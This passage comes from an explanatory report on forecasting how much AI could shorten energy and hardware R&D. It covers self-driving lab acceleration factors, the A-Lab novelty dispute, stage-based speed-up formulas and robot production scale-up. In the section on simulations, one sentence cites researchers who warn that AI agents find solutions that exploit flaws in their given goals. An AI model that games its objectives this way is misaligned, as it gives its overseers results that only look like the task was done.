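Design work is the most plausible place for AI to cut costs. The indirect costs that drove up the price of American reactors included head-office engineering, purchasing, cost estimating and scheduling, much of which is desk work. AI that can redraw a plant overnight after a rule change might also prevent some of the rework on site. However, the 72 percent figure describes the increase between 1976 and 1987 and includes supervisors, temporary buildings and taxes, so it is not an estimate of the possible saving.

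Reducing complexity itself would be harder. According to IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, the costs of highly complex technologies fall slowly with experience because engineers can hardly simulate them or test them in a laboratory. If AI made the simulations good enough, developers could find some faults before building anything, and the gap between one plant and the next would matter less. Nobody has shown this for a whole power plant. Good engineering can also make a plant more expensive when designers aim at something other than cost, as happened with the AP1000.

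AI could lower the cost of every plant by adapting its design to the local soil and climate in an afternoon. But the crew would still be building something it had not built before, so the savings from repetition would be no larger. Those savings could even shrink if cheap redesign led developers to give every customer a different plant.

Unit size depends mostly on physics and economics. AI may help engineers design smaller reactors that can be made in a factory. Schmidt describes small reactors as an attempt to move nuclear power towards the middle of the grid. But better design software can't settle the empirical question of whether the savings from factory production would outweigh the savings lost by making reactors smaller.

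The best evidence is on site work, although it concerns machines more than software. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated that automated concrete placement and better-managed deliveries would bring the cost of an American containment building 34 percent below its 2017 level, though still 30 percent above its 1976 level. Better scheduling alone might raise productivity substantially. In the worker interviews, missing tools and materials accounted for 27 percent of unproductive time, or about 20 of every 100 scheduled hours. If software had eliminated all of that waiting, productive time would have risen from 25 hours to 45, which is an upper limit based on sites from around 1980.

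For technologies with low experience rates, a one-off reduction of this kind can save more than any likely change in the experience rate. Foundations, buildings and other civil works make up 30 to 50 percent of a reactor's cost. If automation cut all of these costs by 34 percent, the plant would cost 10 to 17 percent less. At an experience rate of 2 percent, the industry would need five to nine doublings to save as much, and five doublings would take the total from 107 reactors to more than 3,000. A forecaster who expects AI to make reactors or fusion plants cheaper should therefore estimate which costs it removes, and by how much, before assuming that it raises their experience rates to that of solar panels.

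## What AI has sped up in the laboratory so far

Most measurements of AI's effect on hardware research come from the two earliest stages, discovery and testing. The published figures range from 1.3 to more than 30,000, largely because researchers measure different things. A forecaster needs to know what the researchers counted, what they compared it with, and which stage each figure describes.

*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) quotes a Microsoft blog post about the company's search for new battery materials. Microsoft estimated that supercomputers alone could examine perhaps 1,000 candidate materials, compared with 32.5 million in 80 hours once it added AI, or 32,500 times as many. This ratio compares the number of candidates examined using AI with the number examined using a slower way of computing, and it covers only the first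 step of discovery. No laboratory would have made and tested 32.5 million materials, so the ratio doesn't show how much sooner a better battery will go on sale.

### Acceleration factors

Figures from self-driving laboratories are more useful to a forecaster because they concern physical experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces these laboratories to Eve, a robot that screened possible drugs and used each round's results to choose the next. Many of today's systems choose experiments by Bayesian optimisation. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks an experiment whose predicted result is good or still very uncertain.

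The acceleration factor, which the first section introduced, is a ratio of two counts of experiments:

acceleration factor = *n*(reference) / *n*(AI)

Here *n* is the number each method needs to reach the same target.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 33 published acceleration factors for self-driving laboratories, with a median of 6 and a range from 1.3 to 100. Only about 40 percent of the 111 studies it started with compared the laboratory's performance with a reference. Researchers whose system did badly have little reason to publish such a comparison, so the typical laboratory probably does worse than the median.

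Researchers ran real experiments for both methods in only 7 of the 33 cases. The median of those seven is 18, well above 6. In 19 cases, the software chose from a table of experiments people had already done, so it could not try anything outside the table. In the remaining 7, researchers used a computer model instead of a laboratory.

The factor tends to rise with the number of variables, such as temperatures and ingredient amounts, because the number of experiments needed grows faster for random search than for software that learns from its results. Suppose good results occur only within a particular tenth of each variable's range. A random search then needs about 7 experiments for an even chance of finding a good result with one variable, 69 with two and 693 with three. The trend is loose, though, and the factors for problems with four variables range from 1.4 to 100.

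### How the target and the reference method change the factor

Even a single set of experiments can give very different speedup factors, depending on the target. One robot in the review searched for the toughest design of a small barrel-shaped structure, and its developers compared it with a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times. The speedup factor was 18 for reaching the best design in the grid and 56 for reaching the best design the software had found.

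The reported speedup depends at least as much on the method used for comparison. For films that had to balance conductivity against heating temperature, one group's software needed 100 times fewer experiments than a random search. Another group reported a factor of 20 for a similar problem, but compared its software with a rival algorithm.

Few researchers choose experiments at random, so the most useful comparison for a forecaster is with skilled people. Only two of the 33 factors involve a human, and both are 1.3. One compares a human with random search, so it doesn't measure AI. In the other, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, and the software needed 10.

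With only one variable, that was an easy problem for people. Adesiji and colleagues also describe a test with ten variables, in which 50 expert chemists and a software optimiser tried to raise a reaction's yield. The chemists' yields were 15 percent higher over the first five experiments, but the optimiser had overtaken them by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. The advantage over people is probably larger than 1.3 on complicated problems, but two comparisons are too few to tell how much larger.

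### Fewer experiments and earlier results

*Autonomous optimization of non-aqueous Li-ion battery electrolytes* (Dave, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) describes Clio, a robot that mixes liquid electrolytes and measures their conductivity. Clio searched mixtures of three solvents and a salt, and found six good electrolytes in 42 experiments over two working days. Dave and colleagues estimated from simulations that a random search by the same robot would need about six times as many experiments to come within 1.5 percent of the best conductivity. At the same pace, that would have taken about 12 working days, so the software saved only about 10.

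The sixfold reduction in experiments also depends on seeking a mixture within a few percent of the best. Many of the mixtures conduct well, so the software had almost no advantage for targets below 95 percent of the best value. In the same simulations, its best mixture after 40 experiments was only about 2.5 percent more conductive than the one random search had found.

Small battery cells containing the electrolytes delivered 5 to 13 percent more charge after fast charging than cells with a standard mixture. But the researchers had picked the standard mixture in advance, so the comparison doesn't show what a chemist could have achieved with two days of experiments.

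Adesiji and colleagues conclude that self-driving laboratories get top results "six times faster" than random sampling, but they counted experiments rather than days. Running fewer experiments can take longer. Suppose a random search needs 60 ageing tests of a month each, and a self-driving laboratory's software needs 10. A laboratory with 60 test channels can finish the random search in one month. The software must have some results before it can choose the next tests, so its 10 tests would take ten months one at a time, or two months in two batches of five.

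Choosing better experiments also doesn't make each one shorter. In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) describe one of their own systems, which could take 1,200 measurements an hour but took only about 100 when studying slow reactions. They also warn that processes developed with tiny samples are often hard to scale up, which could add time at the manufacturing stage. The acceleration factor leaves out the time people spend building the robot and choosing the variables. But robots can work through the night, so a self-driving laboratory can beat a human team by more than its acceleration factor indicates.

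### The search for a solid electrolyte

Microsoft searched for a solid electrolyte to replace the liquid in lithium-ion batteries. *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team generated possible new materials by swapping elements in known crystals. They filtered these first with fast machine-learning models, then with slower physics calculations on the candidates that were left.

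| Requirement | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Generated from known crystals | 32,598,079 |
| Predicted to be stable | 589,609 |
| Enough lithium, and blocks electrons | 8,795 |
| Withstands the battery's voltage | 583 |
| Lets lithium move easily | 147 |
| Reasonably cheap, soft and light | 23 |

Nobody had previously reported the compositions of 18 of the 23. The computing took less than 80 hours on about 1,000 virtual machines.

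Chen and colleagues then tried to make four materials, three from the final list and a new crystal form of a known compound. Three attempts produced the ordinary form of that known compound instead. The fourth material, a chloride of sodium, lithium and yttrium, apparently had the predicted structure but conducted poorly. The team had predicted 0.12 millisiemens per centimetre at room temperature but measured 0.0022 at 100 °C, where ions move more easily. The energy barriers they measured in this family of materials imply that conductivity falls 30-fold to 150-fold from 100 °C to room temperature, so the room-temperature prediction was more than a thousand times too high. For comparison, Clio's best liquid electrolyte reached 13.7 at room temperature.

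The IEA commentary describes all 23 candidates as new and as having the right characteristics, which is an overstatement because the list consists of predictions. Chen and colleagues were still testing other candidates when they published, so these four attempts are not the complete results.

Such searches may let poor conductors through partly because their machine-learning models underestimate the energy barriers that ions must cross. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) reports this error in several general-purpose models, though further training on the material in question corrects much of it. Chen and colleagues used a model of this type to filter for lithium movement, but the error can't be the whole explanation, because their final conductivity figures came from slower physics calculations, which were also wrong.

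The search also did not feed the result of each synthesis back into the model before researchers chose the next candidate, as closed-loop discovery does. *Breaking Bottlenecks* treats this feedback as more important than the number of candidates. AI has identified millions of stable inorganic structures, but laboratories had made only several hundred of them when the review *From prediction to realization* appeared.

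Cheaper calculation is still a gain, and it extends well beyond batteries. Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, collected 2,507 published comparisons between AI and other methods of analysis. Where AI replaced scientific computing, such as physical simulation, it cost about 614 times less on average. It also performed better in 41 percent of those cases, and was cheaper but worse in 45 percent. Results were weakest in engineering, where most comparisons were with ordinary statistics and AI was both worse and more expensive in 39 percent. A forecaster can therefore assume a large speed-up for some of the time a project spends on simulation, but this evidence doesn't cover time spent making and testing things.

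### The A-Lab and the dispute over new materials

The A-Lab, the robot laboratory in Berkeley, automates the step that held up the electrolyte search. Its robots mix powders, heat them, and identify the product by X-ray diffraction, since the pattern of X-rays a material scatters depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software proposes recipes based on published ones. If those fail, it uses the results to design new ones.

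In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues originally reported that their A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The paper's first title had "novel" in place of "inorganic".

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), chemists at Princeton and University College London, disagreed in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They examined each product, including two that needed human help, and concluded that none was new. They found that the software had misread many of the diffraction patterns, and they thought that about two thirds of the products were probably known compounds with a disordered structure. The calculations behind the targets give every atom a fixed place, so two metals might alternate in a regular pattern. In a real crystal, the two metals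 often share the same places at random. Chemists already knew many of these disordered versions, and X-ray patterns can't always distinguish them from the ordered ones.

In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explained that by "new" they had meant new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that they had mistakenly left in the software's training data. They also rechecked the patterns by hand and judged four more compounds inconclusive, which left 36 successes out of 57. Outside reviewers examined the new analysis.

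The correction withdrew the claim of novelty, but part of the dispute remains. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces an ordered or partly disordered version of the target, while Leeman and colleagues want proof that the atoms are in the predicted order before they accept the product as a different material. Szymanski and colleagues also acknowledge that many samples contained prominent byproducts.

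For forecasting, the recipe counts are more useful than the number of compounds made. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, or about 21 a day, and 30 percent of them worked. The IEA's figure of up to 100 times more samples a day than a human-run laboratory would fit this run only if the human-run laboratory made about one sample every five days. The learning step also contributed less than the term "self-driving" suggests, since 30 of the 36 compounds came from recipes based on the published literature and only 6 from recipes the software designed after failures.

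Slow reactions caused 11 of the 17 clear failures. The researchers obtained two of the missing compounds by grinding the powders again by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. Chen and colleagues also noted that autonomous laboratories had yet to confirm that the compounds they made had useful properties.

### Newer laboratories and newer software

Some newer laboratories make more samples and also test how they perform. In early 2026 the Chinese start-up MatSource Tech set up an AI-driven platform that makes and tests more than 100 solid electrolyte samples a day, about five times the A-Lab's rate in 2023, according to *Breaking Bottlenecks*. The review still treats such systems as prototypes. The number of electrolytes that go on to work in a battery would be a better measure of progress than samples per day.

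The software that chooses experiments may also be improving. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a robot mix food colouring to match three target colours. They compared Bayesian optimisation with Claude Opus 5, a language model that could write and run its own code. They did not tell the model that the task involved colours.

| Target | Mixtures needed, Bayesian optimisation | Mixtures needed, language model |
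|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 |

The language model used up to 52 percent fewer mixtures than the Bayesian software, which is itself AI, for an acceleration factor of about 2. But each method had only one run per colour, and the Bayesian software's first 12 mixtures were random samples, which could account for the whole gap of 11 mixtures on each of the first two colours. The robot made a mixture every five minutes, so the language model saved about an hour. The researchers chose this task as a cheap way to test methods before using them on expensive experiments, and they don't claim the result extends to other materials.

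### The study that MIT disowned

These results come from individual experiments and calculations, so they don't show what happens when a company gives AI to its scientists. For a few months, one study seemed to show this. In November 2024, Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at MIT, posted a paper which claimed that AI had greatly increased productivity and discovery at a materials laboratory while making the scientists less happy. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered the findings, and the Nobel laureate economist Daron Acemoglu called the paper "fantastic", according to Futurism.

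Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor later took concerns about the paper to MIT, which carried out a confidential review. On 16 May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that the author was no longer at MIT. Privacy law prevents MIT from publishing the outcome of its review, so the public doesn't know exactly what was wrong.

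The paper's claim of a 39 percent rise in patenting had already spread into discussions of energy. SolarQuarter's *AI's Power Surge*, a summary of the IEA commentary, includes the figure without naming the study. The IEA updated its commentary five days after MIT's announcement, and the current version doesn't include the figure. A forecaster who finds it in an older report should remove it, along with any estimate that depends on it, and treat AI's effect in that setting as unknown rather than zero.

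### Evidence that would show a shorter path to a product

Simulated benchmarks are good for comparing algorithms because researchers can test every method on the same problem hundreds of times. But they leave out equipment failures, impure samples and everything that happens after the search. Single cases such as the A-Lab include those difficulties but usually lack a comparison. For example, nobody knows how many of the A-Lab's 57 targets a team of chemists would have made in the same 17 days.

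Publication statistics cover far more research but measure something further from a product. Bianchini and colleagues analysed more than five million papers to see which introduced a term that later papers reused. After adjusting for differences such as the authors' affiliations and earlier citations, the chance of introducing such a term was about 16 percent for papers that used both AI and supercomputers and 5 percent for those that used neither. They caution that the gap may exist because the most capable researchers adopted the tools first. A new term is also weak evidence of a useful material, since a compound can get a name and many citations without ever working in a battery.

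The strongest evidence would come from a field experiment like the one the MIT paper appeared to report. A company could randomly assign AI tools to some of its battery projects, then measure how long each project takes to produce a cell that passes a car maker's tests. It would have to count abandoned projects too, just as a reference class has to include failures.

Such an experiment would need many projects. Suppose project times typically vary by a factor of about 1.6 around the median, and each group has 20 projects. If the AI group finished 1.5 times faster, the 95 percent range for the true speed-up would be about 1.1 to 2.0. Detecting a speed-up of 1.2 reliably would take more than 100 projects in each group, and few companies have that many.

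Dated commitments from companies would be weaker evidence but easier to collect. The IEA commentary mentions Mitra Chem, a battery materials start-up that has raised $80 million on a promise to cut the time from laboratory to production by more than 90 percent. That would be a more than tenfold speed-up and, unlike an acceleration factor, it covers elapsed time across several stages. To test the promise, an outsider would need to know when the company first made each material in the laboratory, when a factory began producing it, how long rivals took with similar materials, and which materials the company abandoned.

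## Turning faster research steps into a forecast for the whole project

Running one-sixth as many experiments speeds up only part of one or two stages of a project, so a forecaster has to combine that speed-up with those of the other stages.

### Adding up the stages

Suppose a project takes *T* years without AI, and stage *i* takes a share *f*ᵢ of that time. If AI gives the stage a speed-up of *s*ᵢ, it now takes *T* × *f*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ years. When each stage starts only after the previous one ends, the new total is the sum of these terms. The overall speed-up *S* is the old total divided by the new one, so *T* cancels out:

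S = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + … + fₙ/sₙ)

The table applies this to a 50-year path, matching the IEA's rough average of 30 years to first sale and 20 more to the mass market. The split of the first 30 years and all the speed-ups are illustrative.

| Stage | Years without AI | Speed-up | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and design | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Testing | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Demonstration and manufacturing scale-up | 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
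| Deployment | 20 | 1.25 | 16.0 |
| Whole path | 50 | 1.85 | 27.0 |

Averaging the four speed-ups, weighted by each stage's share of the time, overstates the speed-up of the whole project. The average is 3.4, which implies a product in under 15 years. But a stage that runs ten times faster takes hardly any time afterwards, so slow stages make up most of the time that remains.

If AI made discovery instantaneous, the total would fall only from 27 years to 26. Speeding up deployment by a factor of 3 instead of 1.25 would cut it to 17.7 years. However much one stage speeds up, if the others stay the same, the whole project speeds up by at most a factor of 1/(1 − f), where f is that stage's share of the original time. For a stage that takes a fifth of the time, the limit is 1.25.

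For a technology already in development, *S* depends only on the stages that remain. A battery chemistry that has finished the discovery stage has 40 of its 50 years left, and the same speed-ups would shorten those to 26, for an *S* of 1.54. A forecaster who divided the 40 years by the whole-project figure of 1.85 would expect the battery more than four years too early.

### What the formula leaves out

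In real projects, stages often overlap. Suppose a company starts preparing its factory halfway through a ten-year test programme, and the preparation takes ten years, so the two stages together take 15 years. If AI makes testing three times faster, factory preparation can start after 1.7 years and finish after 11.7. The company saves 3.3 years, half of what it would save if the stages ran one after the other. But AI could also save time without making any stage faster, by allowing more overlap. For example, it could make early results reliable enough for the company to order equipment sooner.

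Most stages include time spent on failed attempts. If each attempt at a working cell takes 2.5 years and one in four succeeds, the stage takes ten years on average. AI that raised the success rate to one in two would halve that without shortening each attempt. The speed-up of a stage is therefore the product of two gains, one from shorter attempts and one from fewer of them. Fewer failures could also make a technology more likely to succeed at all, but the formula leaves this out because it describes only projects that finish.

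Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, treats research productivity as the product of four factors: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing them. Multiplying suits success rates but not durations, because it would imply that making one step ten times faster makes the whole project ten times faster.

A project might also skip a stage. Without the 6.7 years of demonstration and scale-up, the path in the table takes 20.3 years, a speed-up of about 2.5. An electrolyte that existing battery factories could use without new machinery might come close to this. Replacing a demonstration with a simulation is riskier. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that simulations can filter out bad ideas but cannot replace physical tests, partly because AI agents are good at finding solutions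 that exploit flaws in the goals they are given.

Rework can cancel a speed-up. Suppose that each time a design reaches scale-up, a fault has a one-in-four chance of sending it back to testing. Testing and scale-up then run 1.33 times on average. If faster but shallower testing raises that chance to one in two, they run twice on average, which takes 50 percent longer and cancels a speed-up of 1.5.

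### How economists model the slow steps

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks a similar question about the rate of progress in a whole field. The paper treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. A parameter, θ, sets how much weak tasks limit overall progress. At θ = 1, excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. At θ = −1, the weakest tasks dominate, as slow stages do in the formula above (Amdahl's law). Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about −1, although they studied differences between people on research teams, not between machines.

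Jones assumes that machines and other non-labour inputs account for a third of research spending. With θ = −1, even infinitely capable AI raises the rate of progress by no more than these multiples:

| What AI does infinitely well | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour tasks | 1.44 |
| All of the non-labour tasks | 2.25 |
| Those, plus 25 percent of the tasks people do now | 4 |
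| Those, plus 90 percent of the tasks people do now | 225 |

These limits are higher than those from the stage formula. Making a third of a project infinitely fast would give 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5, while Jones gets 2.25, which is 1.5 × 1.5. The second factor of 1.5 arises because a laboratory that no longer pays for a third of its work can spend 50% more on the rest. In hardware, this helps only where spending more speeds up the work. A battery company can buy more test channels and test more cells at once, but it can't pay to finish a two-year ageing test in one year.

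AI has to take over about half of the tasks people do now to produce a tenfold speed-up, however good it is at them. Jones concludes that Amodei's "powerful AI" would produce less than a tenfold speed-up in any field with θ = −1 where computers can't do at least that share. The multiples also describe the initial jump, and the gain shrinks over time where each advance makes the next one harder, as with computer chips.

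*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) studies a different mechanism. The number of researchers grows slowly, but the stock of computers can grow as fast as people invest in it. If AI makes research depend more on computers, investing in them makes each researcher more productive. The resulting growth then pays for more investment.

"Economic Impacts of AI-Augmented R&D" estimates how much computing power and researchers' skill each contributed to progress in 136 experiments in image recognition and object detection. The results imply that a laboratory using deep learning should spend 29 to 44 percent of its budget on computing, whereas most American science and engineering fields spend less than 20 percent on equipment. If all American research came to depend on capital to the same degree, productivity would grow by 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year, 1.7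 to 2 times the average since 1948.

This is weak evidence about hardware. In computer vision, experiments are computations, so more computers mean more experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues also note that computing may contribute less where good data are scarce. Their model lets computers replace researchers fairly freely, equivalent to θ = 0 in Jones's model. That fits their data, but it would poorly describe a laboratory waiting for a furnace. Their result is close to the 1.85 in the example above only by coincidence.

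### A task-by-task estimate from biomedicine

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, worked from individual tasks. They divided a biomedical project into nine, from reviewing the literature to publication, and collected 20 speed-ups from 16 publications. From the lower figures they took a speed-up of 2 for current AI. From the higher ones they took 100 for desk work and 25 for laboratory work, to represent far more capable future systems. Their formula adds time that AI can't shorten:

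total time = compressible time / speed-up + incompressible time

This is the stage formula with one stage's speed-up set to 1. They apply it to a three-year project with 24 months of desk work and 12 months of laboratory work, 3 of which depend on biological processes such as cell growth.

| Speed-ups | Desk work | Laboratory work | Fixed time | Total months | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
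| None | 24 | 9 | 3 | 36 | 1 |
| 2 for both | 12 | 4.5 | 3 | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 for desk work only | 0.2 | 9 | 3 | 12.2 | 3 |
| 100 for desk work, 25 for laboratory work | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.6 | 10 |

The three fixed months make up 8 percent of the original project and 83 percent of the accelerated one, so the tenfold speed-up depends almost entirely on the assumption that only three months are fixed. If six of the 12 laboratory months were fixed, the overall speed-up would be 5.6-fold, and with nine it would be 3.8-fold. A hardware project with long ageing tests would be closer to the lower figures.

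The factors of 100 and 25 also come from the most favourable cases. Some measure throughput, such as a robot that isolates 2,000 bacterial colonies an hour, and Hebenstreit and colleagues warn against confusing this with speed. Working time can also differ greatly from elapsed time. In publishing, which they count as desk work, reviewers spend about six hours on each round of review, but one study found that the process took 17 weeks. AI that did the six hours in minutes would save less than a day unless the waiting time also fell.

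They also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led, which lasted six years on average. All seven who answered the question thought the factor for designing experiments was too high, and seven of the eight said the same about running experiments and generating hypotheses. Specialists have often underestimated technical progress in energy, so these doubts are weak evidence on their own. The estimate stops at publication, which for a new battery would come well before a factory makes it.

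### The argument from abundant research labour

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that experiments, equipment and waiting will slow progress, but in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* they argue that abundant research labour would loosen these limits. If experiments were the scarce input, it would be worth using the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choose the best ones and analyse the results. Investors would have strong reasons to pay for more equipment. People could move from desk work to running experiments, often in parallel, until robots took over. In some fields, including materials science, simulations could often replace physical experiments. If they are right, the time R&D took when research labour was scarce is a misleading base rate.

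Their calculation depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. In research, they give thinking a weight of 70 percent and physical work and equipment a weight of 30 percent, and they let more of one make up for less of the other. With physical inputs held constant, an 80-fold increase in thinking would at first make progress ten times faster. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

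The answer is very different for Jones's median field, where θ = −1. With the same weights on thinking and physical inputs, no amount of thinking can make progress more than 1/0.3, or 3.3, times faster until someone adds physical capacity. Most of the disagreement comes from the value of θ, which probably differs between fields and possibly between stages of the same technology.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a less favourable assumption, that extra researchers first take on the work they can do in parallel and progress then increasingly waits for experiments that have to run in order. Under this assumption, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort raises productivity growth to about 20 percent a year, not far above the 15 percent needed for a tenfold acceleration. They concede that the case is then no longer clear, especially if new ideas also get harder to find, but they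 keep their forecast of a century of progress in a decade.

### The drug industry as a test

Drug research has produced fewer new drugs per dollar even as some of its steps became vastly more productive. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of R&D, after inflation, had fallen about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. They called the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law spelled backwards. According to a review quoted in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster.

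Faster laboratory work does not necessarily lead to more products. Tomašev and colleagues similarly warn that using AI to generate ideas may only "shift the backlog to the laboratory bench".

But drug approvals are an imperfect test. They measure output per dollar, not the time a project takes. *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* explains that the industry's successes also made its work harder. New drugs have to compete with old ones that became cheap when their patents expired, which pushes companies towards diseases that are harder to treat. Generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90 percent now. Without better tools, the decline might have been steeper. Not all physical research follows this pattern, since solar costs have fallen.

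Supporters of the abundant-labour argument can reply that drug companies tested more candidates without getting better at choosing them, and that AI would also improve the choice. Scannell and Bosley's model provides a basis for this reply. They define a test's predictive validity as the correlation between how candidates score in it and how well they work in patients. In the model, raising this correlation by 0.1 can matter as much as testing 10 or even 100 times as many candidates.

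A simplified version shows why. Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidates and picks the one with the highest score, with scores and true quality both measured in standard deviations above the average. The highest score is typically about 3.2. If the correlation between score and true quality is 0.4, the chosen candidate's true quality is on average only 0.4 × 3.2, or about 1.3. Testing 10,000 candidates raises the highest score to about 3.9 and the true quality to about 1.5. Testing only 1,000 but raising the correlation to 0.5 gives a true quality of about 1.6.

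The drug record since 2010 offers some support. Annual approvals have roughly doubled from between 20 and 30. Scannell links the improvement to genetic methods that match the cause of a disease to the patients who have it, which makes tests more predictive. The improvement is modest compared with the earlier decline, and partly reflects a shift towards drugs for rare diseases.

Whether AI will choose better hardware candidates is still unclear. Scannell doubted that it would soon transform drug research, because the available training data come from the same unreliable tests. In the Microsoft-led search for a solid electrolyte, the calculations overestimated one material's conductivity more than a thousandfold, an error that affects which candidates are chosen rather than how many are screened. Battery makers have an advantage over drug companies because they can test the actual product early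 instead of relying on animals. A forecaster could check whether AI chooses better by comparing the share of AI-chosen candidates that pass the next stage with the share of those chosen by people.

### Setting ranges and finding the stage that matters most

A forecaster who accepts the abundant-labour argument can still use old durations to set the baseline, *T* and the *f*ᵢ, and put any claim about AI into the *s*ᵢ, where others can check it. A tenfold speed-up would cut the 50-year path to five years. Even if the first three stages took no time, deployment would have to run four times faster to finish in five years.

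The low end of each range can come from measured savings in elapsed time on similar work, or be 1 (no speed-up) if nobody has measured any. The high end depends on how much of the stage is waiting that nobody can shorten. If a sixth of the testing stage is unavoidable ageing, its speed-up can't exceed 6. Design and simulation have more room, but their low end should still be modest. AI was both better and cheaper than the existing method in only 15 percent of the engineering comparisons that Manso and colleagues collected, though their data end in early 2025.

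The next table gives an illustrative range for the speed-up at each of the four stages. Each row changes one speed-up and keeps the other three at their original values. With all four at their original values, the forecast is 27 years.

| Stage | Range of speed-ups | Total years at the low end | Total years at the high end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and design | 3 to 100 | 29.3 | 26.1 | 3.2 |
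| Testing | 1.5 to 6 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| Demonstration and manufacturing scale-up | 1.1 to 3 | 29.4 | 23.7 | 5.8 |
| Deployment | 1 to 2 | 31.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 |

Discovery has by far the widest range of speed-ups but affects the total least. Deployment affects it most, despite having one of the narrowest ranges, because it still takes 16 of the 27 years. A forecaster with a week to improve this estimate should study how fast factories, permits and customers move rather than whether AI will make discovery 10 or 100 times faster.

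The path takes 39 years if every speed-up is at its low end and 15 if every one is at its high end. A simulation that drew the four speed-ups independently would rarely reach either extreme, and its range would probably be too narrow, because AI good enough to make testing six times faster would presumably help with factories too. It is safer to draw one value for how capable AI becomes and set all four speed-ups from it.

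The baseline also needs a range. The four power technologies in Gross and colleagues' sample took between 39 and 55 years. Applying the overall speed-ups of 1.3 to 3.3 to that range gives 12 to 43 years for a fifth technology, if it succeeds and divides its time between stages as in the example. The upper figure, with AI, is longer than the 39 years the quickest of the four took without it.

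## Estimating how fast factories and supply chains can grow

Once a product works, its spread depends on how quickly companies can build factories and supply them with parts. Under Wright's law, this growth in production also lowers the product's cost. A forecaster can estimate the growth from how fast output of other goods rose after a sudden jump in demand, or by counting the factories, workers and components that the new output would need. Using both methods is worthwhile because their estimates can differ several-fold.

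In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Epoch AI researchers Denain and Rivière (2026) did both for robots. They suppose that robots become able to do most manual work, so demand is nearly unlimited and money is no obstacle. They also assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, which makes their result a baseline for claims that AI could do it faster.

### Growth after past demand shocks

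Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a war or similar shock forced manufacturers to expand quickly. For each case, they compared yearly output growth before and after the shock. A growth figure of 2.8 means that each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's.

| Case | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
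| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

From these they infer that a shock makes production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times faster. Rubber and drones fall outside that range. The rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with massive government funding. Drone makers began in workshops and reached more than 2 million drones a year without conventional factories, but the worldwide growth rate rose only modestly.

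The range applies to the yearly multiplier rather than the growth rate. Production of robotic arms grows by about 9 percent a year, which is a multiplier of about 1.09. A shock of this size would raise annual growth to between 52 and 140 percent. Applying the range to the 9 percent itself would wrongly give only 12 to 20 percent.

Denain and Rivière then imagine a shock at the end of 2027, when they expect companies to be making about 200,000 humanoid robots and 500,000 four-legged ones a year. In this scenario, three years of faster growth raises annual output to 10 to 30 million humanoids and 15 to 60 million four-legged robots by the end of 2030.

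The estimate for humanoid robots starts from weak data. Companies made only about 16,000 in 2025, mostly for research or marketing, and output was doubling every six months. Extending that trend to 2031 gives about 75 million a year. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, so they lengthen the doubling time to nine months before applying the shock.

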